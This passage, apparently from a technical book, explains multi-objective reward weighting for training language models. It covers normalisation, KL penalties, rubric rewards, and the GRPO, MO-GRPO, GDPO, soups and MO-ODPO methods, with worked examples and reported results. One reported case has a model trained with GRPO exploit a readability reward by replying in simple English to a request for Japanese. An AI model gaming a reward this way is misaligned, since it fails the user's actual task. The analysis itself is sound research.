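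Fixed weights still have a good case. They are simple, and positive weights never make a dominated model the best available. They also apply the same exchange rate between helpfulness and harm to every prompt. Suppose a model gives up four units of helpfulness to avoid the last unit of harm on medical questions, but could avoid another unit of harm on coding questions by giving up only one unit of helpfulness. Allowing one more unit of harm in medicine and one less in coding would leave total harm the same and add three units of helpfulness. Fixed weights rule out this kind of inconsistency, at least at the true minimum of the weighted sum.

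On a convex front, a constant exchange rate may not distort the choice. Someone who worries more about each further unit of harm will still want a Pareto-optimal model, and some weight vector selects it. Fixed weights can become a problem when the front moves. In the worked example, equal weights hold harm at 0.25. Suppose users bring tasks on which a poor answer is four times as bad for them, so that L₂ becomes 4(1 − x)². The same weights now select x = 0.8, and harm rises to 0.64. This increase is the right response if the exchange rate expresses what the developer values. If the developer chose equal weights only because they gave an acceptable level of harm, the increase is a mistake, and bringing harm back to 0.25 would require a weight of 0.8 on harm.

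### Is one scalar reward enough?

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps the rewards for different goals separate, have long objected to reducing them to a single number, or scalar. Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018), in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, observed that ethical, legal and safety frameworks for AI all involve weighing factors that may conflict. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) were more favourable to scalars, arguing in *Reward is enough* that maximising a single reward in a rich environment could give rise to intelligence and all its associated abilities. They noted that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives and even risk aversion. They regarded multi-objective learning as a formulation for particular cases and preferred to solve the general problem.

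Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that Silver and colleagues had this backwards. A scalar is a list of rewards with one entry, so a method that handles lists can also handle scalars, but the reverse isn't true. They also repeated the known result that linear weights miss some Pareto-optimal solutions.

That result limits weighted sums, but not scalar rewards in general. A reward equal to helpfulness minus the square of harm is still a single number, and it penalises each further unit of harm more than the last. To show that no scalar reward is adequate, the critics need preferences that no scalar reward can capture, and they offer two candidates.

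Lexicographic preference puts safety first and considers helpfulness only to break exact ties. No finite weight on safety reproduces it, because any given gain in helpfulness will outweigh a small enough loss of safety. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no other scalar function can represent this ordering either. The problem is smaller in practice. If safety scores change only in steps of 0.01 and helpfulness runs from 0 to 1, weighting safety more than 100 times as heavily as helpfulness gives the same ranking.

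The other candidate, preferences about averages, seems more serious. Hayes and colleagues describe a traveller who may want to balance different aims on every journey, or only over many journeys. Suppose a fast journey scores 1 for speed and 0 for comfort, a comfortable one scores the reverse, and the traveller wants the lower of the two long-run averages to be as high as possible. Alternating averages 0.5 on both, which beats making the same kind of journey every day. But if each kind of journey earns a fixed reward, alternating earns the average of the two rewards, and making the better-rewarded journey every day earns at least as much. Only a reward that takes past journeys into account could express what this traveller wants.

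Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Parts of the brain may value food and drink on a common scale, but their relative values change with hunger and thirst. This is evidence against fixed weights in animals, but weaker evidence against scalar rewards, since a single reward could depend on how hungry the animal is.

The two sides disagree mainly about how well people can design a scalar reward, and less about what one can express. Silver and colleagues accept that a suitably chosen reward could in principle induce any behaviour, but their hypothesis concerns the abilities that emerge from pursuing a reward, and they don't offer a method for writing one that captures human values. Their example is an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects and might, as a result, learn to use tools or build a company. Vamplew and colleagues thought this agent closely resembled the paperclip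 maximiser, a hypothetical superintelligent machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. They would add objectives for safety and ethics, but that might not be enough if the exchange rate between pebbles and harm is fixed. If the number of pebbles is unlimited, enough of them will offset any given amount of harm.

Hayes and colleagues object to the usual practice of choosing weights by trial and error. An engineer who stops as soon as the behaviour seems acceptable may have settled for a trade-off far worse than the best available, and has also made a decision that belonged to someone else, such as the government responsible for a reservoir. Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of a wet clutch, which should engage both quickly and smoothly. The earlier study got acceptable results with one scalar reward. The later one compared several ways of combining the two goals, and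 some produced better control than the earlier study achieved.

They also argue that a single total makes mistakes hard to diagnose. If a robot breaks a vase, an agent with one value estimate might report only that swerving would have reduced the value by 3.451. An agent with separate estimates could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. Its owner could then judge whether the estimate or the priorities were wrong. Developers of language models can get part of this benefit with little extra work by recording each reward separately, even when the training update uses only the sum.

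## Normalising the weights and putting objectives on one scale

The exchange rate between two objectives depends only on the ratio of their weights, so weights of 3, 1 and 1 set the same trade-offs as weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Training with the two sets can still produce different models, because the total of the weights affects the size of each training step and the relative strength of the KL penalty. The ratio also means little until the developer has decided what counts as one unit of each objective.

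### Dividing the weights by their total

Suppose a user gives helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity weights of 3, 1 and 1. To normalise them, the developer divides each weight by the total, 5, which gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Every model's weighted sum is then a fifth of what it was, so the ranking of the models, and therefore the best model, stays the same.

The gradient also shrinks to a fifth, so with the same learning rate each step of gradient descent moves the parameters a fifth as far. Multiplying the learning rate by 5 restores the original steps. Most developers train language models with Adam or a similar optimiser, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. A common factor in the weights therefore nearly cancels, though it can still matter if the training code caps the gradient's length at a fixed value.

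### How the total interacts with the KL penalty

With a KL penalty, normalising the weights changes the best policy as well as the steps. Let R(y) be the weighted sum of the rewards for response y. For one prompt, training maximises

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π₀(y)]

where both sums run over all possible responses. The best policy has the same form as the one behind DPO, with R in place of a single reward:

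π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove it, take logarithms, which gives R(y) = β log [π\*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. Putting this in place of R(y) turns the quantity to maximise into

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π\*. The best policy is therefore π\*, or, with the weighted sum written out,

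π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( (w₁r₁ + … + wₖrₖ) / β )

where ∝ means "proportional to". The weights and β enter only as the ratios wᵢ/β, so doubling every weight has exactly the same effect as halving β.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give response A, which scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness and brevity, and response B, which scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for the other two. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, A's total is 3 and B's is 2. If β is 1, the best policy makes A e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely as B, so A gets 73% of the probability. After normalising, the totals are 0.6 and 0.4, the ratio falls to e^0.2, or about 1.2, and A gets 55%. To get back to 73%, the developer would have to divide β by 5 too.

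Normalising the weights is useful when users set their own. A user who enters 30, 10 and 10 wants the same trade-off as one who enters 3, 1 and 1, but without normalisation the larger weights produce a policy that strays further from the reference model, as if β were ten times smaller.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, rely on weights that add up to one for another reason. They take the best policy for each objective on its own, all with the same β, and show that the best policy for the weighted sum is proportional to

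π₁^w₁ · π₂^w₂ · … · πₖ^wₖ

Each of these policies contains a factor of π₀, so the product contains π₀ raised to the total of the weights. Normalised weights sum to 1, so π₀ appears once, as in the formula for π\*. Weights of 3, 1 and 1 would give π₀ to the fifth power, and therefore the wrong policy.

GRPO is an exception to the rule about doubling the weights because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Doubling the weights doubles that standard deviation too, so the advantages don't change. GRPO usually subtracts the KL penalty separately, after computing the advantages, so the penalty's relative strength doesn't depend on the sum of the weights. In variants that skip the division, it does depend on the sum.

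### Zero weights, negative weights and a fourth objective

An objective with zero weight still has zero weight after normalising, so it drops out of the sum. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer AI agents, deliberately allows this so that a developer can switch off one dimension of the score for some kinds of training data. With a KL penalty, the reference model still affects how the policy treats a dropped objective, because under the formula for π\*, two responses with the same weighted reward keep the relative probabilities that the reference model gave them. If harmlessness has zero weight and the reference model is cautious, the trained model will keep some of that caution wherever the other rewards don't favour a harmful response.

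Dividing the weights by their total can fail when some of them are negative. A negative weight turns a reward into a penalty, which may be what the developer wants, but weights of 1 and −1 add up to zero, so the division is impossible. Weights of 1 and −3 add up to −2, and dividing by that gives −0.5 and 1.5, which reverses both signs and trains the model to do the opposite of what the developer asked. A safer method is to change the sign of the objective itself, so that its weight is positive, or to divide by the sum of the weights' absolute values.

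When weights are normalised, adding an objective reduces the weight of each existing one. If a developer adds humour with weight 1 to the original 3, 1 and 1, the normalised weights become 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The exchange rates among the first three objectives are unchanged, but each of their weights has fallen by a sixth. With a KL penalty, this weakens their pull away from the reference model, even if every response gets the same score for humour. In that case, adding humour without normalising would leave the best policy unchanged, but with normalising the policy changes just as if β had risen by 20%.

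One way to contain this is to fix the weights of broad categories first. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark that scores AI agents on building financial spreadsheets, does this with 129 criteria. If a criterion doesn't apply to a task, the others in its category take over its share in proportion to their own weights, so the category's total stays fixed. Changing a criterion's base weight still doesn't change its share of the final score by the same proportion. In one case, a 65% cut to a criterion's base weight reduced its share by only about 55%, from 2.31% to 1.03%, because the cut also reduced the total used to normalise the weights.

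### Rubrics as rewards

Normalised weights are common in training with rubrics, which are checklists of what a good response to a particular prompt should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. A second language model acts as judge and decides whether the response meets each criterion. The reward is

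r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if not. Essential criteria have weight 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. Gunjal and colleagues phrase pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so every weight is positive and every reward lies between 0 and 1.

Gunjal and colleagues divide by the rubric's total weight, which varies between prompts, to make the rewards comparable. As a result, a mistake lowers the reward less when the rubric is longer. Missing one essential criterion lowers it by 0.18 in a rubric with a total weight of 5.6, and by 0.36 in a rubric with half that weight. GRPO, which they used, removes this effect if it divides by the standard deviation, because all the responses in a group are scored with the same rubric and any common factor cancels. Dividing by the total weight then makes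 the rewards easier for people to read but does not change the advantages.

Some rubrics use negative weights for behaviour to avoid. The standard formula, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives it, divides the weighted total by the sum of the positive weights and then limits the result to between 0 and 1. With weights of 3, 1 and −2, a response that meets both positive criteria but also makes the error scores (3 + 1 − 2)/4, or 0.5. A response that only makes the error would score −0.5, which the limit raises to 0. A response that meets no criteria and makes no error also scores 0, so the penalty has no effect on responses that meet none of the positive criteria.

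The exact weights may matter less than the choice of criteria. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the weighted sum did worse overall than giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. They concluded that fixed weighted sums give more control but "can be brittle". *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and changed only how they were weighted and combined, which did not consistently improve the quality of the evaluation.

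### Three ways to rescale an objective

Normalising the weights doesn't help if the objectives use different scales. A weight of 1 on length in thousands of tokens has the same effect as a weight of 0.001 on length in tokens. With learned rewards, the scale is often an arbitrary result of how developers trained the reward model. Scales can differ even between criteria scored by the same judge. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may correctly separate responses that meet a criterion from those that don't, yet leave a much wider gap between their scores on some criteria than on others, so that equal weights produce unequal gains.

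Developers usually rescale objectives in one of three ways. Min–max scaling subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range, which puts everything between 0 and 1. Standardising subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Ranking replaces each value with its position in the batch. Here is what each does to four responses, one of which has a much higher reward than the others:

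| Reward | Min–max | Standardised | Rank, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.85 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.11 | −0.57 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.22 | −0.28 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.70 | 1 |

Min–max scaling keeps the relative distances between responses and discards the original units, but the two most extreme values set the scale. If the 10 were 100, the other three responses would all fall between 0 and 0.03, and the differences between them would barely affect training. Scaling by the reward's theoretical limits avoids this, but learned rewards often have no such limits.

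Standardising also keeps relative distances, and a single outlier usually distorts it less. But it discards how much the responses differed. If every response to a prompt is almost equally safe, standardising stretches the tiny differences until they look as large as the difference between a safe answer and a dangerous one on another prompt. Some of those differences will be noise in the reward model.

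Ranking discards everything except the order, so it gives the same result for any increasing transformation of the reward. It works well with outliers and with reward models whose scale has no clear meaning. However, it treats a catastrophic response the same as one that came last by a small margin.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, compromise by using a soft rank that still reflects large gaps in reward. They compare each response with every other in the batch, pass each difference in reward through the logistic function, and average the results. Their method trains one model to follow many weight vectors. The soft ranks help choose which weight vectors to train on, but the model learns from the raw rewards. Replacing the ranks with min–max scaling changed the results little, so the main benefit of ranking here was that it did not require knowing each reward's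 range.

It also matters which responses supply the mean and standard deviation. If the developer measures them once, on a fixed set of responses, then dividing a reward by its standard deviation has the same effect as dividing its weight. The exchange rate changes, but it is still the same for every prompt, and everything that holds for fixed weights still holds. If the developer measures them afresh in each group of responses, the method becomes

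advantage = Σᵢ (wᵢ/σᵢ) · (rᵢ − μᵢ)

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the group's mean and standard deviation for reward i. This is a weighted sum with weights wᵢ/σᵢ, which differ from prompt to prompt and drift as the model learns. Suppose helpfulness has a standard deviation of 0.5 on two prompts, while harmlessness has 0.01 on the first and 0.5 on the second. With equal weights, one unit of harmlessness is worth 50 units of helpfulness on the first prompt and one unit on the second. Fixed weights rule out this kind of inconsistency, and standardising within groups brings it back.

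### What standardising does to the covariance

In the earlier example of Lu and Jiang's covariance law, two objectives had equal weights, variances of 0.04 and 0.25, and a covariance of −0.08. The first objective fell because its covariance with the total was −0.02. Its standard deviation is 0.2 and the other's is 0.5, so their correlation is −0.08/(0.2 × 0.5), or −0.8. After standardising, both variances are 1 and the covariance is −0.8, which gives

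Cov(r₁, s) = 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (−0.8) = +0.1

and the same for the second objective. Both now improve. In their original units, the first rises by 0.02η and the second by 0.05η. Standardising has done the work of a different weight vector, about 0.71 and 0.29, which lies within the range of 0.67 to 0.76 that improves both objectives.

This works for two objectives with equal weights unless their correlation is −1, because each objective's covariance with the total is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation. It can fail with three. Suppose the first objective has a correlation of −0.6 with each of the other two, which have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. With weights of one third, the first objective's covariance with the total is (1 − 0.6 − 0.6)/3, or about −0.07, so the first objective falls even though all three have the same variance.

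### MO-GRPO

GRPO standardises rewards too, but in most recipes it adds them first. The total then has a standard deviation of one, while the parts keep their original proportions. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out what follows. For a large group, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

Corr(rᵢ, A) = Cov(rᵢ, total) / (σᵢ · σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the total. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the update follows the second reward and nearly ignores the first. MO-GRPO standardises each reward within the group and adds the results, which gives both rewards a correlation of 0.71.

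Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more, and GRPO optimised it to the detriment of accuracy. In one case, Llama-3.2-3B trained with GRPO was asked for easily readable Japanese and replied with a simple English sentence, which contained no difficult Japanese words and scored 0.99 for readability.

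On the whole test set, GRPO raised this model's readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. MO-GRPO raised both slightly, readability to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. A separate language model chose the MO-GRPO model's translations over the untrained model's 69% of the time, and chose the GRPO model's over the untrained model's 36% of the time. MO-GRPO also had the highest preference rate in the four other combinations of model and language tested, which included translation into Chinese.

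A simulated test favoured MO-GRPO more than most real tasks would. A policy chose among 50 actions, and three rewards estimated how good each action was, with very different amounts of noise. GRPO mostly followed the noisiest estimate, and MO-GRPO learned faster. In this test, all three rewards agreed on average about which action was best, so giving more influence to the less noisy ones could only help. When a reward varies a lot because the responses really differ that much, reducing its influence loses useful information.

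Multiplying a reward by a positive number has no effect on MO-GRPO, which Ichihara and colleagues count as an advantage. Developers don't have to tune the scales by hand, but any weights they built into the rewards are also cancelled out. Weights only have an effect if they multiply the standardised rewards.

### NVIDIA's GDPO study

NVIDIA developed nearly the same method and tested it more widely. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, start with two responses to one prompt and two rewards, each 0 or 1. In one case the responses have total rewards of 0 and 1, and in another 0 and 2. The second difference is twice as large, since the better response earned both rewards. But the standard deviation is twice as large too, so GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases. (Their standard deviation divides by one less than the number of responses, which is why the advantages are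 not −1 and +1.)

GDPO standardises each reward separately. If two responses have total rewards of 0 and 1, they differ on only one reward, and their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, they differ on both rewards, and the advantages are −1.41 and +1.41. GDPO then multiplies each standardised reward by its weight, adds them, and standardises the sum across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding objectives doesn't make the updates larger. Without this last step, some training runs failed.

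GDPO can also separate responses with equal totals, as Liu and colleagues say, but with equal weights it needs at least three rewards to do so. Their example has only two. Its three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives no signal. With equal weights, GDPO gives none either. The second reward is 1 minus the first, so the standardised values are opposites and add up to zero. The same happens whenever two rewards have a constant total.

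*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that GRPO cannot distinguish combinations of continuous rewards that have the same total, and treats this as a defect. It may not be one, because if the weights express how much the developer values each objective, two responses with the same total are equally good and training ought to treat them alike. The case of 0 and 1 against 0 and 2 is a better argument that GRPO has a defect, because there it loses a difference that matters under the developer's own weights.

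#### Calling tools

In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. A format reward of 0 or 1 checked the structure of the response, and a correctness reward from −3 to 3 compared the tool calls with the right ones. They trained each model five times with each method and averaged the results on a public test, the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard:

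| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

In this experiment, the format reward never improved without the division, although omitting it is a simpler way to make totals of 0 and 2 count for more than totals of 0 and 1. One likely reason is that the correctness reward has a range six times as wide, so format had little influence on the total. GDPO removes this difference in range. Both rewards had equal weights throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how much of GDPO's advantage GRPO could have matched with a larger weight on format.

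#### Accuracy against length

The second experiment used competition maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. All three models learned to meet the length limit first. On DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, GDPO and GRPO both reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered more under GDPO than under GRPO, where it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

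GDPO's clearest gains in accuracy over GRPO were on AIME, the hardest of the five tests. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and the two larger models scored 2.9 and 2.3 percentage points higher with GDPO. Across the 15 combinations of model and test, GDPO was more accurate in ten, equal in one and less accurate in four. It produced fewer over-long responses than GRPO in all 15. With both methods, however, shorter responses came with a loss of accuracy on AIME, where all three models scored lower than before training.

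GDPO's treatment of rare failures may explain its better control of length. If 15 of 16 responses meet the limit, the standardised length reward is −3.75 for the one that doesn't and +0.25 for each of the others. GDPO therefore penalises each failure more heavily as failures become rarer. This is useful if the failure is serious, but it is a poor way to remove the last few long answers if some of them needed the length.

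#### Changing the length weight

Liu and colleagues then tried to make DeepSeek-R1-7B put correctness first. They kept its weight at 1 and reduced the weight on length in steps to 0.25. They also tried a version in which a short response earned the length reward only if its answer was correct. Each cell shows accuracy on AIME, followed by the share of responses over the limit:

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, paid only if correct | GDPO, paid only if correct |
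|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

Before training, the model had scored 55.4%, with 85.6% of its responses over the limit. Halving the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often the trained model exceeded the limit. The share of responses over the limit rose noticeably only at a weight of 0.25, where it was still below 5%.

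Liu and colleagues attribute this to length being so much easier to learn than correctness that a model maximises it almost regardless of its weight. The early training curves support this explanation. But the weighted sum would produce a similar pattern even with perfect training. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p if it stays within the limit and q if it doesn't, and let w be the weight on length. The average reward is p + w for a short response and q for a long one, so going over the limit increases the reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than w. At a weight of 1, this is impossible. At 0.5, the extra length would have to add more than 50 percentage points, which it probably does on few problems. The weight has to be small before going over the limit increases the reward on many problems.

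Under the second version, a short response earns p(1 + w), so a long one earns more if q is greater than p(1 + w). Take a hard problem that the model solves 10% of the time within the limit and 30% of the time without it, with w at 0.5. Under the first version, the short response earns 0.6 and the long one 0.3. Under the second, the short response earns 0.15 and the long one 0.3. The second version doesn't reward short wrong answers, so the model loses less reward by thinking for longer about hard problems.

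This fits the results. With GDPO and a weight of 1, rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct raised accuracy on AIME by 4.6 points, while the share of over-long responses rose to 12.3%. The effect of the weights also became more predictable for GRPO, whose over-long share rose each time the weight was lowered. For GDPO, nearly all of the change came as the weight fell from 1 to 0.75.

#### Three rewards for code

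In the last experiment, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to write programs. They first used rewards for passing tests and for brevity, giving the brevity reward only if the program passed every test. On four benchmarks, the model trained with GDPO had pass rates 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than the model trained with GRPO, with responses of similar length. When they added a reward for programs that ran without errors, the two models' pass rates were almost equal, but the GDPO model produced fewer bugs and fewer over-long responses on all four benchmarks.

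### Later results and criticism

Several teams have since reported gains from separate normalisation. Ye and colleagues at Apple found that it trained image-captioning models better than GRPO did. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, measured an average accuracy gain of 2% on questions about images. They also describe a problem with adding rewards before normalising them. If two rewards nearly offset each other, the totals hardly differ, so GRPO divides by a tiny standard deviation and turns noise into large advantages.

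*Two is better than one* (2026) isolated the effect by changing only whether the rewards were normalised before or after they were added together. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy held near its peak when the rewards were normalised separately, but peaked early and then drifted down when they were added first. In *LightningRL* (2026), which rewards a model for both accuracy and speed, separate normalisation greatly reduced the share of response pairs with almost identical advantages. This means the training signal differentiates responses more finely, but it doesn't show that the differences match what a developer wants.

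Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, reports the clearest failure of separate normalisation. Verma standardised each part of the book's five-part reward separately in four versions of a search agent. None did better than an agent whose rewards were added first, in a sum where credit for good behaviour depended on correctness. Verma concluded that separate normalisation needs independent rewards, and that the rewards in this task moved together because an agent that searches well finds better evidence but also spends more.

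The four failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because one run crashed or became unstable, another ran out of memory, and the later versions also changed the rewards. The harm comes from negative correlations, such as the one between correct answers and low cost, whereas positively correlated rewards reinforce one another in the covariance formula. With three or more objectives, negative correlations can make one of them worse. Verma's other explanation, that correctness became diluted, is probably more general. Once every reward has the same spread, a correct answer has no more influence than an avoided search unless the developer gives it a larger weight.

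*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents to act as caregivers, makes a similar criticism of GDPO for treating safety as just one of five normalised rewards. A developer can give safety a larger weight after standardising, but that weight sets the value of one standard deviation of safety. How much harm a standard deviation represents depends on the responses the model wrote for each prompt.

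## Letting users choose the weights after training

When the developer fixes the weights before training, every user gets the same trade-off. But users want different things, and a developer may need to compare several models to know which trade-off is acceptable. Training a separate model for each weight vector takes more compute as the number of objectives grows. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 weight vectors for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. Lee and colleagues used 102 GPU-hours to fine-tune the 11 models for two objectives, and each model had only 7 billion parameters. Other methods need less training compute. They average the parameters of a few models, train one model that takes the weights as input, or combine the output probabilities of several models.

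### Averaging parameters

Rewarded Soups, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs one training run per objective. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the developer trains copies of the same model, each on a single reward, to get specialists with parameters θ₁ to θₖ. When a user picks weights that add up to one, the developer computes

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + … + wₖθₖ

and runs the resulting model. This relies on what researchers call linear mode connectivity, which means that models fine-tuned from the same starting point often still work well after their parameters are averaged.

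Nothing guarantees that the averaged model is the best one for the user's weights. It is in the earlier one-parameter example, with L₁ = x² and L₂ = (1 − x)². The specialists are x = 0 and x = 1, and averaging them gives x = 1 − w, which is exactly the minimiser of the weighted sum. But suppose there are two parameters and the losses are

L₁ = a² + 9b², L₂ = 9(1 − a)² + (1 − b)²

The specialists are (0, 0) and (1, 1). With equal weights, averaging them gives (0.5, 0.5), where both losses are 2.5. The best model for those weights is a = 0.9, b = 0.1, where both losses are 0.9. L₂ is far more sensitive to a, and L₁ to b, so a good compromise sets each parameter mainly to suit the loss that depends on it most, whereas averaging puts both parameters halfway.

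A later variant, Bone Soups, trains its specialist models on uneven mixtures of the rewards, with weights such as 0.7 and 0.3, and adjusts the averaging to match. Lee and colleagues found that its range of trade-offs collapsed for some mixtures, including the one with the 0.6 weight that the Bone Soups paper had recommended.

### Giving the model the weights as input

Users can also give a language model the weights in its prompt. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes MO-ODPO, which trains a single model to respond to these weights. At each step, the algorithm draws a random weight vector, writes it in front of the prompt (for example, helpfulness 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2) and samples two responses. Reward models, which are not given the weights, score both responses on each objective. The algorithm treats the response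 with the higher weighted score as the preferred one and applies the ordinary DPO loss to the pair. The model thus learns to vary its responses with the weights.

Gupta and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 models on chat and on summarising Reddit posts, then tested them at 11 weight vectors. Their method achieved better trade-offs than Rewarded Soups and than two methods that put preferences in the prompt. Averaging two models, each trained on one reward with online DPO, gave higher scores on each single reward but worse compromises between them, because each model did badly on the reward it had not been trained on.

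Lee and colleagues could not reproduce this spread of trade-offs on LLaMA-2-7B. Changing the weights barely changed the results, and longer training didn't help much. MO-ODPO uses only which of two responses has the higher weighted score, and a response that is better on both rewards scores higher under every weight vector. The model therefore learns to follow the weights only if it already writes responses that trade one objective against the other. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure more to their setup than to the method, because Gupta and colleagues trained a larger model for longer and updated all its parameters.

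Users may struggle to predict the results of even a model that follows its weights, because it is hard to infer the final losses from the weights, as the one-parameter example showed. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents Multi-Objective Control, a method that also uses the weights as targets for the rewards. It trains the model on the weighted sum but adds a penalty when the mean squared difference between the average rewards and the weights is too large. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty pushes the average rewards towards 0.8 and 0.2. At each step the algorithm rebalances the two terms so that, where possible, the update improves both.

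He and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated fisherman who spends each step either fishing or gathering wood. Training on the weighted sum, with a separate run for each weight vector, mostly led to one activity or the other, while their single model divided its time roughly in line with the weights. The front in this task is a straight line because moving time between the activities always trades the rewards at the same rate. As with the earlier straight front, the best choice is an end of the line for all but one ratio of the weights, so better training on the weighted sum wouldn't have helped.

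The squared difference also penalises rewards that exceed their targets. If the targets are 0.8 and 0.2 and a model could achieve 0.9 and 0.5, the penalty would pull both rewards down, although no user would object to getting more of both. The weighted sum pushes rewards up, and the method tolerates small differences from the targets, but the penalty can still favour a dominated model. The rewards must also be scaled so that a target such as 0.8 is achievable.

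### Combining output probabilities

The product formula from *MPO* gives a way to combine specialists without averaging their parameters. It follows from the form of the best policy under a KL penalty. Suppose πᵢ is the best policy for reward rᵢ alone, and all the specialists share the same β and reference model π₀. For a given prompt,

πᵢ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(rᵢ(y)/β) / Zᵢ

Raise each policy to the power of its weight and multiply the results. If W is the sum of the weights, this gives

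π₁^w₁ · … · πₖ^wₖ = π₀^W · exp( (w₁r₁ + … + wₖrₖ)/β ) / (Z₁^w₁ · … · Zₖ^wₖ)

The Z terms don't depend on the response, so they disappear when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. If W = 1, what remains is π₀ times the exponential of the weighted reward over β, which is the best policy for the weighted reward. For any other total, an extra factor corrects the power of π₀:

π\* ∝ π₀^(1−W) · π₁^w₁ · … · πₖ^wₖ

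Suppose a cautious reference model answers a prompt 20% of the time and refuses 80% of the time, so the odds of an answer are 1/4. The helpful specialist raises the odds to 4, and the harmless specialist lowers them to 1/16. With weights of 0.5 each, the combined odds are √(4 · 1/16), or 1/2, so the combined policy answers 33% of the time. With weights of 1 each, the product of the specialists' odds must be divided by the reference odds, which gives odds of 1, so the best policy answers half the time. Without that division, the odds would be 1/4 and the policy would answer 20% of the time, the same as the reference model, even though the helpful specialist multiplied the reference odds by 16 and the harmless one only divided them by 4.

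#### Why token by token is only approximate

The formula applies to whole responses, but a language model writes one token at a time and can't list every possible response. Multi-objective decoding, a method by Shi and colleagues, therefore combines the specialists' probabilities for the next token, rescales them, picks a token and repeats. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives both the whole-response formula and a token-by-token rule for a related method. The rule differs from the formula because it rescales the probabilities at every token, by an amount that depends on the text so far.

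Suppose two specialists each begin half their responses with "Well" and half with "So". After "Well", both always give the same careful answer. After "So", the helpful specialist gives a reckless answer 90% of the time and a refusal 10% of the time, and the harmless specialist does the reverse. With equal weights, the whole-response formula gives the careful answer √(0.5 · 0.5) = 0.5 and the other two √(0.45 · 0.05) = 0.15 each. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives the careful answer a probability of 62.5%. The token-by-token rule produces it only 50% of the time, because both specialists choose "Well" half the time and their later disagreement after "So" doesn't affect the choice of first word. An exact rule would have to account for every possible continuation before choosing each token.

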